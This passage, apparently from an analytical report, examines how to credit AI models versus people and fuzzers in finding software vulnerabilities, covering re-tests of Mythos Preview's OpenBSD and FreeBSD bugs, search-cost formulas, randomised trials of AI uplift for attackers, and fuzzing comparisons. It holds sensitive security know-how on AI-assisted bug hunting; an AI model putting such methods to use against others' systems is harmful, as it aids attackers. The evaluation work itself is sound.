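Accounts differ on whether Semgrep's models had tools. Some later commentary describes them as running in Claude Code with access to various tools. Semgrep's own write-up says the whole-file test follows Anthropic's method, but it describes only a simple prompt and doesn't mention tools or letting the models run the code. This matters because Mythos Preview could test suspected bugs on a running copy of OpenBSD. If Semgrep's models could only read the code, their failures don't show how they would have performed in Anthropic's scaffold. An assessor should ask Semgrep for the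 full logs before relying on the result.

Eight runs are also too few to rule out modest success rates. A model that finds a bug in 31% of runs will fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for a team that can run the model hundreds of times on the right file.

Vidoc Security had people choose the file and left only the choice of lines to the model, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The model divided each file into pieces, and a separate agent then examined each piece. Each agent concentrated on its assigned lines but could open other files to check a suspicion. In the FreeBSD file, the vulnerable function was piece 30 of 42.

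Both models found the FreeBSD overflow in all three runs, as well as a flaw in how Botan, a cryptography library, decides which certificates to trust. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug, also in all three runs. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg bug or a certificate flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The closest wolfSSL run reported a missing check on the length of a hash, but the real flaw was that the code accepted types of hash unsuitable for the key. A maintainer who added only the length check would probably have left the flaw open.

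Opus 4.6 failed to find the OpenBSD bug in eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. If the set-up made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's group would be only 1 in 165. Vidoc's splitting of the file is one likely reason for the difference, but Vidoc also gave its agents access to the repository and used different prompts. The choice of model still mattered, because GPT-5.4 never correctly identified the OpenBSD bug at the file level in either test.

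Vidoc's method cost less than $30 per file. At the full $30, searching 300 well-chosen files would cost $9,000, and searching all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million.

### What the re-tests cannot show

In all three re-tests, people chose code that they knew contained a serious bug, so they never had to decide which project to search or when to give up. Becker and Martin raise this objection to AISLE's test and report a broader test of their own. They ran Theori's product, Xint Code, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on whole subsystems, including about 29,000 lines of OpenBSD's network code, and say it found all three showcased bugs. Searching a whole subsystem is much harder than searching one function, but Theori has a product to sell, and it chose the subsystems because they contained the bugs.

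None of these tests included Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected organisations, so they don't show how much better it would have done than the other models under the same conditions. Mythos may have needed many attempts to find the OpenBSD bug even after reaching the right file.

A prompt that looks neutral can also contain hints. Vidoc's prompt for Botan named a second file that the agent could inspect. Vidoc explains that the planning step chose the line ranges, but not how the file name got into the prompt. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SEC-bench Pro* that earlier benchmarks supplied error logs or descriptions that could name the vulnerable function. Their own benchmark's prompt withholds the location of the flaw but gives the source folders, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect. An evaluator should publish the complete prompt and test how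 much the success rate falls without each hint.

A model's training data could also reveal the bugs. The April re-tests mostly used models that were probably trained before Anthropic described them, so memorization is unlikely to explain those models' successes. Newer models may have been trained on Anthropic's explanation and several discussions of it, so memorization is harder to rule out for them.

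A re-test also needs a strict definition of what counts as the same bug. *SEC-bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 made the V8 engine crash in 58 of 103 tasks, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended flaw. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the numbers were 42 and 23. The difference is subtler in Becker and Martin's FreeBSD finding. They report the mistake in a library outside the kernel, whereas Vidoc's agents searched the kernel's own copy. Both findings show that a model can recognise the mistake, but Vidoc's test targeted only the kernel copy.

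### False alarms and the cost of a search

A re-test on one file also leaves out the false alarms that the same method would raise in other files. AISLE's follow-up partly accounts for them. Fort built a scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. One request summarizes how outside data could enter the file, a second looks for bugs, and several more rounds try to reject false alarms. Fort ran six models three times each on the FreeBSD file. They found the overflow in 13 of 18 runs and raised a related false alarm in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. He doesn't report finding the showcased OpenBSD bug this way.

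GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three of those runs, but in only two of eight with Semgrep's simple prompt. Fort's prompts were tuned for memory errors in C and included sample bugs, so they suited the FreeBSD overflow better than they would suit a missing permission check.

Fort argues that the result would be the same for any folder that contains the vulnerable file, because the scanner examines each file separately. He is right about the chance of finding the bug, but scanning more files produces more false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files of FreeBSD's remote-call code, using two models that anyone can download. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidate findings and kept 30 as valid. Only one of the 30 was a real defect, and it was not the showcased overflow.

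Gemma had missed the overflow because it hallucinated a length check that the code doesn't contain. In 17 further scans of the same file, it reported the overflow every time. The other model, GPT-OSS-20b, reported the overflow in the first scan, but the checking rounds discarded the report. When clearbluejar repeated the checks 14 times, the report passed 11 times. The first run alone would have given a misleading answer about either model.

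These results suggest plausible numbers for a worked example. Suppose that one bug is hidden somewhere in N files, and that

- scanning costs c = $0.10 per file
- the scanner raises f = 0.6 false alarms per file, which matches Gemma's 30 findings in 50 files
- reviewing each one costs r = $50, the lowest figure in Pesoli and colleagues' range (half an hour at $100 an hour)
- the scanner reports the bug and keeps the report h = 80% of the time, if it reads the right file
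- the search includes the right file with probability g

Over many such searches, the average cost of each bug found is

N × (c + f × r) / (g × h)

| Search area | Files | g | False alarms | Average cost per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | 1 | 100% | 0.6 | $38 |
| The right subsystem | 50 | 100% | 30 | $1,900 |
| The top 1% in a model's ranking | 350 | 90% | 210 | $14,600 |
| The whole kernel | 35,000 | 100% | 21,000 | $1.3 million |

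The model is equally good at recognising the bug in every row. The cost rises because nobody has told the model where to look, and almost all of that cost is human review. The ranking cuts the cost by about 99%, even though it leaves out the right file 10% of the time. In this example, a better ranking would save far more than a cheaper model.

Clearbluejar also improved the checking by adding a step in which the same model traces each finding back to see whether an attacker could reach it. This reduced Gemma's 30 findings to 5. The overflow was not among the 30, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and the new step kept it in all five runs. At 0.1 false alarms per file, the whole-kernel search would cost about $220,000 per bug found. But clearbluejar designed the step after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove, so it may do worse on other code.

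The whole-kernel row is probably too pessimistic. A real kernel contains many bugs, so the cost of the search would be spread across them. False alarms may also be rarer outside the remote-call code. Fort scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, and hundreds of findings survived the checks, not 21,000. All his scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees. He then used coding assistants to help review only the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores, and several were real, unfixed bugs. Reviewing 40 findings at $50 each would cost $2,000, but it would miss any real bug the scanner ranked lower.

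## Measuring what people added

Reviewing findings, as Fort did after his scan of the FreeBSD kernel, is only one of the jobs people do in a discovery credited to AI. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a review of research on analysing compiled programs, warns that a model's ability is hard to separate from an analyst's expertise when researchers under-report such work. The table lists the main jobs, except choosing the target.

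| What people do | Can it affect the search itself? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Write instructions | Yes, especially if they contain hints | Repeat the run with a plain request |
| Build a test environment | Yes, if the model needs one to test its ideas | Count the hours and repeat the run without it |
| Steer the run | Yes | Log each intervention and repeat the run without it |
| Discard false alarms | Only by throwing away a correct finding | Mix in findings whose status is already known |
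| Prove impact | Rarely, because the bug is already known | Count the hours per working demonstration |
| Judge severity | No | Compare the model's ratings with independent ones |
| Persuade maintainers | No | Count the hours and the reports accepted as valid |

Instructions, test environments and steering can determine whether the model finds a bug. For example, SLYP's rivals failed to prove any of the Windows bugs because they had no way to run a test on Windows. Severity ratings and negotiations with maintainers come after the discovery and determine whether anyone can use it.

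Discarding false alarms is harder to classify, because its contribution depends on what the headline number counts. Review adds nothing to a count of candidate findings, but every vulnerability in a count of confirmed ones is there because a reviewer confirmed it, unless a memory checker or another automatic test did.

### Logs, hours and repeat runs

An intervention is anything a person does during a run that changes what the model does next. A log should record when each intervention happened, what the person typed or changed, and what they already knew about the bug. Restarting a frozen program gives the model no hints, but telling it to check how a function counts its inputs may reveal most of the answer.

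Accounts written afterwards are a poor substitute for a log. In June 2026, engineers at Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, build a fuzzing lab for a heavily reviewed C library. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the engineers gave the model a narrow goal and no instructions on how to reach it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) adds that they ran the agent repeatedly and refined the prompts. Both accounts can be true, but an outsider can't tell how much the refinements mattered.

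The number of interventions is not a good measure either. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recorded 48 people's clicks, function visits and questions to a language model while they analysed two compiled programs. The ten best performers asked an average of 29 questions and the ten worst asked 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that which function people asked about, and when, mattered more than how many questions they asked.

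A better test is to save the state of the run just before an intervention, then restart it several times with the person's help and several times without it. Suppose the model finds the bug in 9 of 10 restarts with the help and in 3 of 10 without it. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 3/9, which means the help was needed in about 67% of the successes. If the help had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

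Hours of human work are easier to collect, but the total has to include time spent on findings that turned out to be wrong:

hours per confirmed bug = (set-up + steering + review of all candidates + follow-up on real bugs) / confirmed bugs

If a team spends 40 hours on set-up, 10 on steering, one on each of 200 candidates, and two more on each of the 50 that turn out to be real, it spends 350 hours in total, or 7 per confirmed bug. If it logged only the time it spent on the real bugs, it would report 3 hours per bug. The team should also report set-up hours separately, because a second search with the same environment won't need them again.

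Having a non-expert repeat the run measures how much the expert's judgement mattered. One non-expert should get the expert's prompt and test environment, and another should get only the source code and a one-sentence request. If the first does as well as the expert and the second finds nothing, the expert's contribution was preparing the prompt and test environment. The assessor should check the model's raw output as well as what the non-expert submits, in case the non-expert dismissed a correct finding, as nearly happened with the PHP flaw. The reporter who found a WordPress flaw with free models shows that a non-expert can succeed, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

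Blind review tests whether people judge a finding differently when they know it came from an AI. The assessor puts findings from the model, human auditors and a fuzzer into the same format, removes anything that identifies the source, and adds some known bugs and known false alarms. Two reviewers then judge each finding independently. Anthropic's outside firms know they are reviewing Claude's findings, so their 94% confirmation rate doesn't come from a blind test.

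The assessor should publish how often the reviewers agreed and what unit that rate is based on. Two of Basque's colleagues independently scored 96 written solutions on eight points each. They agreed on 98% of the points but gave identical marks to only 85% of the solutions. If reviewers disagree on the severity of 15% of findings, a model that disagrees with one reviewer equally often may be no worse than a second reviewer.

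### Evidence from severity checks

Echo, which sells software supply-chain security, compared Mythos's severity ratings for 27 of its findings that had received CVEs with ratings from maintainers and independent scorers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of the 27 ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. Mythos had rated eight findings critical, and only one of those ratings was right.

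With 27 cases, the true error rate for similar findings could be from about 34% to 69%, but a larger check suggests the sample was not unusual. Echo's totals imply that 16 of the 23 findings Mythos rated high or critical (70%) kept one of those two ratings. In the May figures Anthropic published, 1,094 of 1,587 real findings (69%) kept one.

In two of the errors, Mythos missed how much access an attacker would already need. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical because one customer could interfere with another's tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A flaw in the storage program MinIO dropped from critical to medium because the attacker would already need a master credential for the whole system and could only read data.

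Both flaws were real, so the reviewers added nothing to their discovery, but they did stop maintainers from treating the flaws as emergencies. It's unclear how much of this work requires a person. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything critical without explicit guidance. Models also raised far fewer false alarms about pyca, a Python cryptography project, when they could read its security documentation. An evaluator could give Mythos each project's documentation and ask it to rate the same 27 flaws again. If most of the errors disappeared, that would suggest Mythos had mainly lacked a written description of who can do what in each system, which maintainers need to produce only once.

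Most of Anthropic's candidates had no outside review. Help Net Security reports that this was true of 21,119 of 23,019 (92%) in May 2026, and by 2 November it was still true of 83% of a larger total. The headline claim that no human had ever checked them is too strong, because Anthropic's staff had confirmed some findings that they had not yet sent out. Severity ratings in the unreviewed group could be more or less accurate than in the 27, since Anthropic did not choose findings for review at random.

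### Patch the Planet

In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched on 22 June 2026, people reviewed every security finding before a maintainer saw it. Trail of Bits engineers reproduced the evidence, compared each finding with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. They also wrote patches in each project's preferred form. OpenAI says this review was needed because its own models produce many false positives.

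In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and reported finding hundreds of bugs. They submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and filed 51 public issues. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests, and 19 of the issues had been closed with a fix. Some of the pull requests added tests or features, so 64 isn't a count of vulnerabilities. Much of the security work went through private channels and is missing from these numbers.

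Neither company reports how many candidates the engineers rejected or how long the review took. Trail of Bits says it cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers. If 24 of them worked 40 hours each, they spent 960 hours that week, or about 50 per project. An assessor who had the real figure and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities could compare the project with an ordinary audit.

Trail of Bits estimates that the fuzzing lab, which the model built in less than a day, would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. OpenAI puts the saving at "at least several weeks". Nobody built a second lab by hand to check, and both companies have an interest in reporting a large saving. But the people making the estimate build such labs for a living, so they seem unlikely to be wrong by enough to erase the saving.

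A merged patch is limited evidence that a person persuaded maintainers a vulnerability was real, because maintainers may merge a change for other reasons. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a change to OpenSC, a smart-card library, that removed a function that often attracts automated bug reports. One developer thought the maintainers had made the change to get fewer reports, not because they considered the code dangerous. An assessor should therefore count reports that maintainers explicitly accept as vulnerabilities separately from changes that they merge.

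### Trials of people with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far, which covered attackers' work from start to finish, including finding vulnerabilities. The researchers ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. All were less skilled than expert attackers, and the researchers analysed novices and more technical participants separately.

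On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, which is unsurprising for a trial of this size. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and an 18-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit or with one twice as large as the trial found.

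Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was significant. Comparing only finishers can also make AI look less useful than it was, because AI may help slower people finish who would otherwise have given up. Refusals hindered some participants too, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

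Basque and colleagues tested 24 experts as well as 24 novices. Each participant analysed two compiled programs of 26 functions, with a language model available for one, chosen at random. Both programs contained vulnerabilities that participants had to explain. The researchers divided each person's score by the minutes taken. Novices scored 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98% when calculated from unrounded scores. Experts showed no significant change.

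The paper also gives the novices' rate as 0.06 in a comparison it describes as covering work without the model. This is close to the average of 0.04 and 0.07, so it probably combines both conditions. If it were the true baseline, the gain would be closer to 17%. Measuring points per minute also favors people who stop early. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes gets a higher rate than someone who scores 6 in 70.

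The models may have made participants worse at finding vulnerabilities in particular. The more often participants used a "find vulnerability" button, the lower they tended to score, though this may be partly because people who are stuck are more likely to press it. Three people reported a memory error that did not exist after the model suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. The models were from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

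Newer agents solve the same tasks without a person. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models Basque's two programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each scored within one point of the best human participants on a seven-point scale. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the British trial's challenges. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. People intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

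The trial and the repeat differed in more than the model. Participants in the trial had chatbots, while Claude Code could act on the target system directly. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target. Evaluators should reset every system between runs so that a later model doesn't get credit for an earlier one's work.

Other studies are less useful for separating people's work from AI's:

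- *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gave 31 experts and 31 novices at Meta an hour without its Llama 3 model and then an hour with it. Everyone worked in the same order, so practice or tiredness could look like an effect of the AI.
- NeuroGrid, a hacking contest, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 teams of people alone. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the others. The teams chose their own group, and the more skilled or motivated ones may have chosen AI.
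- Fredrikson, Kolter and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent came second overall, but they compared people with AI, not people with and without it.

Reports of the NeuroGrid contest also disagree about who benefited. Help Net Security says that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) says that experienced groups gained and less skilled ones did worse. Rank in the contest is a result of using AI, so it can't replace a measure of skill taken beforehand.

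No published trial appears to have measured how many new vulnerabilities experts find in real software with and without a current agent. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of patching whose design could be copied. Participants will work both with and without a language model in a balanced crossover, where half start with the model and half without. Hidden tests will check whether their patches remove the flaw. A trial of discovery could use the same design with recently fixed bugs that were absent from the models' training data, and count both the bugs reported and the false alarms.

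### Whether review deserves the credit

Some security professionals argue that review, not discovery, is the scarce input. SRLabs, which sells audits, says the capacity to verify findings is the limiting factor. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes* goes further and argues that the scarce resource was always the person who could confirm and fix a flaw. Trail of Bits says finding bugs is now "the easy part."

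The opposing argument is that reviewers would have had nothing to confirm without the AI's candidate flaws. The security company Forescout used AI to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, software for Wi-Fi login pages, including one its analysts had missed in an earlier manual review. Palo Alto Networks told Axios that it found 75 bugs with AI, compared with 5 to 10 in a usual month (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026), but its staff may also have spent far more time searching than usual.

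A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. A team has 400 hours of expert time. Without AI, its experts find and confirm 10 bugs. A model then gives them 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are real. Each candidate takes an hour to review, so the experts review 400 and confirm 120 bugs.

The team would have had 10 bugs instead of 120 without the AI. If the 120 include those 10, the AI was necessary for 92% of the result. Expert review was necessary for all of it, because the team would have had no confirmed bugs without the experts. The Shapley value is 65 bugs for the experts and 55 for the AI.

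The scarce input is the one that would add the most confirmed bugs if a company bought more of it. Another 100 candidates would add nothing, because the experts already have 600 that they haven't read. Another 100 expert hours would add about 30 confirmed bugs. If the model had produced only 200 candidates, the experts would have finished early, and extra candidates would have helped more than extra reviewers. SRLabs can therefore be right about what a company should buy, even though the AI was necessary for most of the bugs.

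The AI's probability of sufficiency also depends on the reviewers. In the example, the experts alone would have missed 290 of the 300 real bugs, and adding the AI lets them confirm 110 of those, or 38%. If the experts had 1,000 hours to review every candidate, the figure for the same model would be 100%.

Human review is not always necessary. In the challenges that Claude Code solved, a hidden piece of text proved that each attack had worked, so nobody had to judge. AddressSanitizer can similarly confirm memory errors. An extra checking step that clearbluejar ran with Gemma removed most of that model's own false alarms, which is evidence against Tech Trenches' argument that a system able to clear its own false alarms would not produce so many. Human review deserves more of the credit when the bug is a missing permission check or another logic error, because no automatic test can confirm those.

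Without a project's reviewers, maintainers would still check some of the reports themselves. Trail of Bits's contribution is therefore the difference between what maintainers fixed with its help and what they would have fixed from raw reports, plus the hours it saved them. Anthropic's checked and unchecked reports aren't comparable because its outside firms see the most severe findings first. With maintainers' agreement, Anthropic could measure the effect of outside review by randomly choosing which findings of similar severity get it, then comparing how many the maintainers fix and how long each fix takes them.

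## Testing whether a fuzzer would have found the same bugs

Fuzzing is the main alternative to AI for finding memory errors, and an assessor can test whether it would have found the same bug by running a fuzzer on the code as it was before the fix. The FFmpeg flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found is a good candidate for this test, because the fuzzers that missed it may have been unable to produce a frame with 65,536 slices.

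The test works only for bugs that software can detect. Only 8% of the findings from NOVA, an AI system built by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, belong to types that fuzzers usually catch, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). For most logic bugs, someone would first have to add a check to the program for the rule that the bug breaks, which would give the fuzzer a large hint.

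### Setting up the test

1. Restore the code from just before the fix, and build it with a checker such as AddressSanitizer.
2. Write or choose a fuzz target that leads to the vulnerable code. Pass it the input with which the AI triggered the bug. If the checker stays silent, repair the target before going on.
3. Remove that input from the fuzzer's starting files. Developers often add it to their tests along with the fix, so use the test files from before that date.
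4. Set the length and number of runs in advance.
5. For each run, record how much code the fuzzer covered, when it first reached the vulnerable function and when it first triggered the bug.
6. Repeat each crash on the repaired code. If the program still crashes, the fuzzer has found a different bug.

The second step takes minutes and can save weeks. Fuzzing teams often limit the size of inputs to keep the fuzzer fast. The FFmpeg bug requires 65,536 slices, which take up 64 kilobytes even at one byte each, so a fuzzer limited to 4 kilobytes could not trigger the bug however long it ran.

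Earlier studies recommend runs of at least 24 hours, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* describes an experiment with about 30 such runs per program, with several sets of starting files, including an empty one. Repetition matters because fuzzing is random. If a fuzzer fails in all of k runs, its true success rate per run could still be as high as

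1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 45% after five failures and 10% after thirty.

A run can fail because the fuzzer never reached the vulnerable code, because it reached the code without triggering the bug, or because it triggered the bug and no checker detected it. Team Atlanta separated the first two causes for the Java fuzzer Jazzer, which missed 46 of 54 vulnerabilities in the team's larger test. Jazzer never reached 25 of them, and it reached the other 21 without producing a working attack. Those 25 misses are little evidence of whether Jazzer could trigger the bugs. It may only have needed a better fuzz target or better starting files.

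Coverage figures are therefore essential, but a high figure doesn't show that a fuzzer would have found the bug. Coverage records which lines ran, but not the values they ran with. FFmpeg's slice-handling code runs on ordinary videos too, so a fuzzer could cover every line of it without ever trying a large slice count. An average for the whole project is even less useful, because coverage is uneven. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* acknowledges that some code is harder to fuzz.

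A useful result might be that the fuzzer reached the vulnerable function in all 30 of its 24-hour runs and triggered the bug in 4. The chance that another 24-hour run would miss the bug, S(T) for that baseline, would then be about 87%.

### The SQLite test of 2024

Google's Big Sleep team ran an early version of this test on a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The bug was in generate_series, an extension that produces a table of consecutive numbers. When a query sets a condition on a column, the extension uses the column's number to choose a position in a short list. SQLite uses −1 as the column number for a row's built-in ID, which the extension did not handle, so a one-line query with a condition on the row ID could make it write to memory before the start of the list (Google Project Zero, 2024).

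Big Sleep, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found the bug after the team gave it a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, could not have found the bug because its fuzz target left out the extension that contained it. Another target included an older version of the function, which did not have the bug. A third set-up could have reached the bug, but few people seem to have used it. The existing fuzzing therefore provided no evidence about how hard the bug was to find.

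The team then ran AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, on a version of SQLite that contained the bug. They checked that the starting files included the words "generate_series" and "rowid". AFL ran for 150 CPU-hours and didn't find the bug. Adding the necessary keywords to its dictionary did not solve the problem. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that triggers it. Code coverage seemed to be a poor guide, presumably because a query about another column runs much the same code.

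AFL would probably not have found the bug quickly with this set-up, but the test's 150 CPU-hours is a small budget. If AFL needed 1,000 CPU-hours on average, it would fail in a test of this length 86% of the time. By 2024, OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed some projects for hundreds of thousands of hours, which would be ample time to find such a bug. The test budget should match the amount of fuzzing the software would have received in practice.

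AFL was also a weak point of comparison. It alters text without following the rules of SQL, the language of database queries, so SQLite rejects most of its inputs as invalid. The Big Sleep team acknowledged this and thought at the time that a fuzzer designed for the specific target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as its own system.

### What more fuzzing would have found

People who doubt an AI discovery often reply that more fuzzing would have found the bug. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, show why this can be cheap to arrange for one known bug and hopelessly expensive for a list of unknown ones. They analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs, and found two patterns:

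- With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time.
- To find one more bug in the same time, it needs to multiply its machines by some factor, and then multiply them by that factor again for the next bug.

Both patterns follow from how fuzzing works. If one input in a trillion triggers a bug, doubling the number of inputs per hour halves the average wait. But a fuzzer tends to find the easy bugs first, and each of those that remain needs a rarer input. The number of extra bugs therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of machines:

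extra bugs = b × log₂(k)

where k is how many times as many machines the fuzzer has, and b is the number of bugs that each doubling adds.

In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Böhme and Falk also say that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, would have at most a 15% chance of finding one. That looks too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

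Suppose a model finds ten bugs in a program that the program's owner has fuzzed for years, and the owner would find one more bug each time they doubled the number of machines running the fuzzer. Finding ten more bugs by fuzzing would take 1,024 times as many machines, and those might not be the ten the model found. Nobody would have paid for that much fuzzing, even though it might in principle have found the same bugs.

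Re-testing a single bug can make fuzzing look more effective than it would be in practice, because the assessor already knows which target to fuzz. If a fuzzer needs 1,000 CPU-hours on the right target, and the project divides its machines equally among 200 targets, the project would use about 200,000 CPU-hours in total before finding the bug. An assessor should report both numbers.

The evidence that each new bug requires exponentially more machines has limits. Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times in recorded runs by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. They point out that real machines would do worse. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes this and reports that well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines. That would reduce the number of machines needed for each bug, but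 it doesn't show that the number stops rising. The direct measurements of vulnerabilities cover only 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, and the runs behind the published graphs lasted either one or eight minutes.

Still, Jazzer's results fit the pattern, since it gained no attacks from about 33 times as many core-hours. The rule matters most for software that people have already fuzzed heavily. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) ran two fuzzers for three days each on programs from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and exposed 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. The number was still rising when the runs ended. The researchers did not try the same on OSS-Fuzz projects because they thought a few more days of fuzzing were highly unlikely to expose anything new. An AI that finds a memory error in a program that has barely been fuzzed may therefore have found a bug that a few days of fuzzing would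 also have exposed.

The fuzzer's own records can help estimate how much it would still find. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see. The basic idea is that if many kinds of crash have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. With f₁ kinds seen exactly once and f₂ seen exactly twice in n inputs, the usual estimates are

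chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

number of kinds still unseen ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If a fuzzer has tried a billion inputs and seen 12 kinds of crash once and 6 kinds twice, it should initially find a new kind about every 23 hours at 1,000 inputs per second. About 12 kinds would remain to be found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the formulas behind these estimates to predict the results of a longer run. However, the estimates cover only crashes that the current set-up can reach. The 12 remaining kinds would not have included the SQLite bug if the fuzz target had left out the extension.

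### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on the same code

Two years later, *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) tested the Big Sleep team's guess about specialised fuzzers by comparing Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Project Zero designed for JavaScript engines. Google runs both on new code in V8. Fuzzilli works continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test for each bug it suspects. The same system, ClusterFuzz, processes the crashes from both and files the reports.

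| April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities after cleaning | 37 | 45 |

The leading tool changes at every step. Big Sleep's 441 reports include many configuration faults with little effect on security, such as a mechanism that did not yet block unsafe settings properly. Counting only reports with a vulnerability label removes most of these faults and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

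Many of Fuzzilli's 178 labelled reports were not separate bugs. ClusterFuzz opened one on 11 May and closed it the same day, without an engineer working on it. Groß thinks it was a second symptom of a bug that already had a report. The two crashes looked slightly different, so ClusterFuzz failed to match them, and fixing one made the other disappear. So he kept only reports that led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. This left 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled reports and 47% of Big Sleep's.

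Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least as large as 45 to 37 would arise by chance in about a third of such comparisons. He doesn't give a cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either system for cost and has put less work into Big Sleep's efficiency than into ClusterFuzz's, so the comparison can't show which tool would find more bugs for the same money.

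The overlap between the two tools was 25% in these production figures, which understate it because engineers fix bugs as they learn of them. Suppose Big Sleep reports a bug the day after it enters the code, and engineers fix it two days later. If Fuzzilli would have needed two weeks to find it, the bug counts as one that only Big Sleep found. Groß therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see how many both tools could find. In these experiments, the overlap was roughly 60%.

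Experiments on old bugs can overstate the overlap. Some of the bugs may have been in the model's training data, and developers may have improved the fuzzer after it missed some of them. The true overlap could be between the two figures, but even at 60%, a substantial share of the bugs could be found by only one tool. Groß recommends using both.

Fuzzilli's design suggests some of the bugs it will miss. According to slides from HITCON, a security conference in Taiwan, Fuzzilli mostly generates programs by making one small change to a program it saved for reaching new code. To trigger the V8 miscount that AFuzz found, a program needs two tables of 33,000 entries each, in opposite branches, with every entry leading to the same place. A program with smaller tables probably reaches almost the same code, so a fuzzer is unlikely to save it and then enlarge the tables. Park and Yun add that the old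 bug that AFuzz started from was in JavaScript code, while the new one needed WebAssembly, another language that V8 runs. Small changes to the old test would not have turned it into the new one.

Low overlap doesn't prove that two tools find different kinds of bug. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports a test by Echo in which three language models examined the same three software libraries. Of their 121 candidate findings, only one was reported by all three models, and 100 were each reported by only one model. Some of this disagreement was probably due to false alarms, and each model ran only once.

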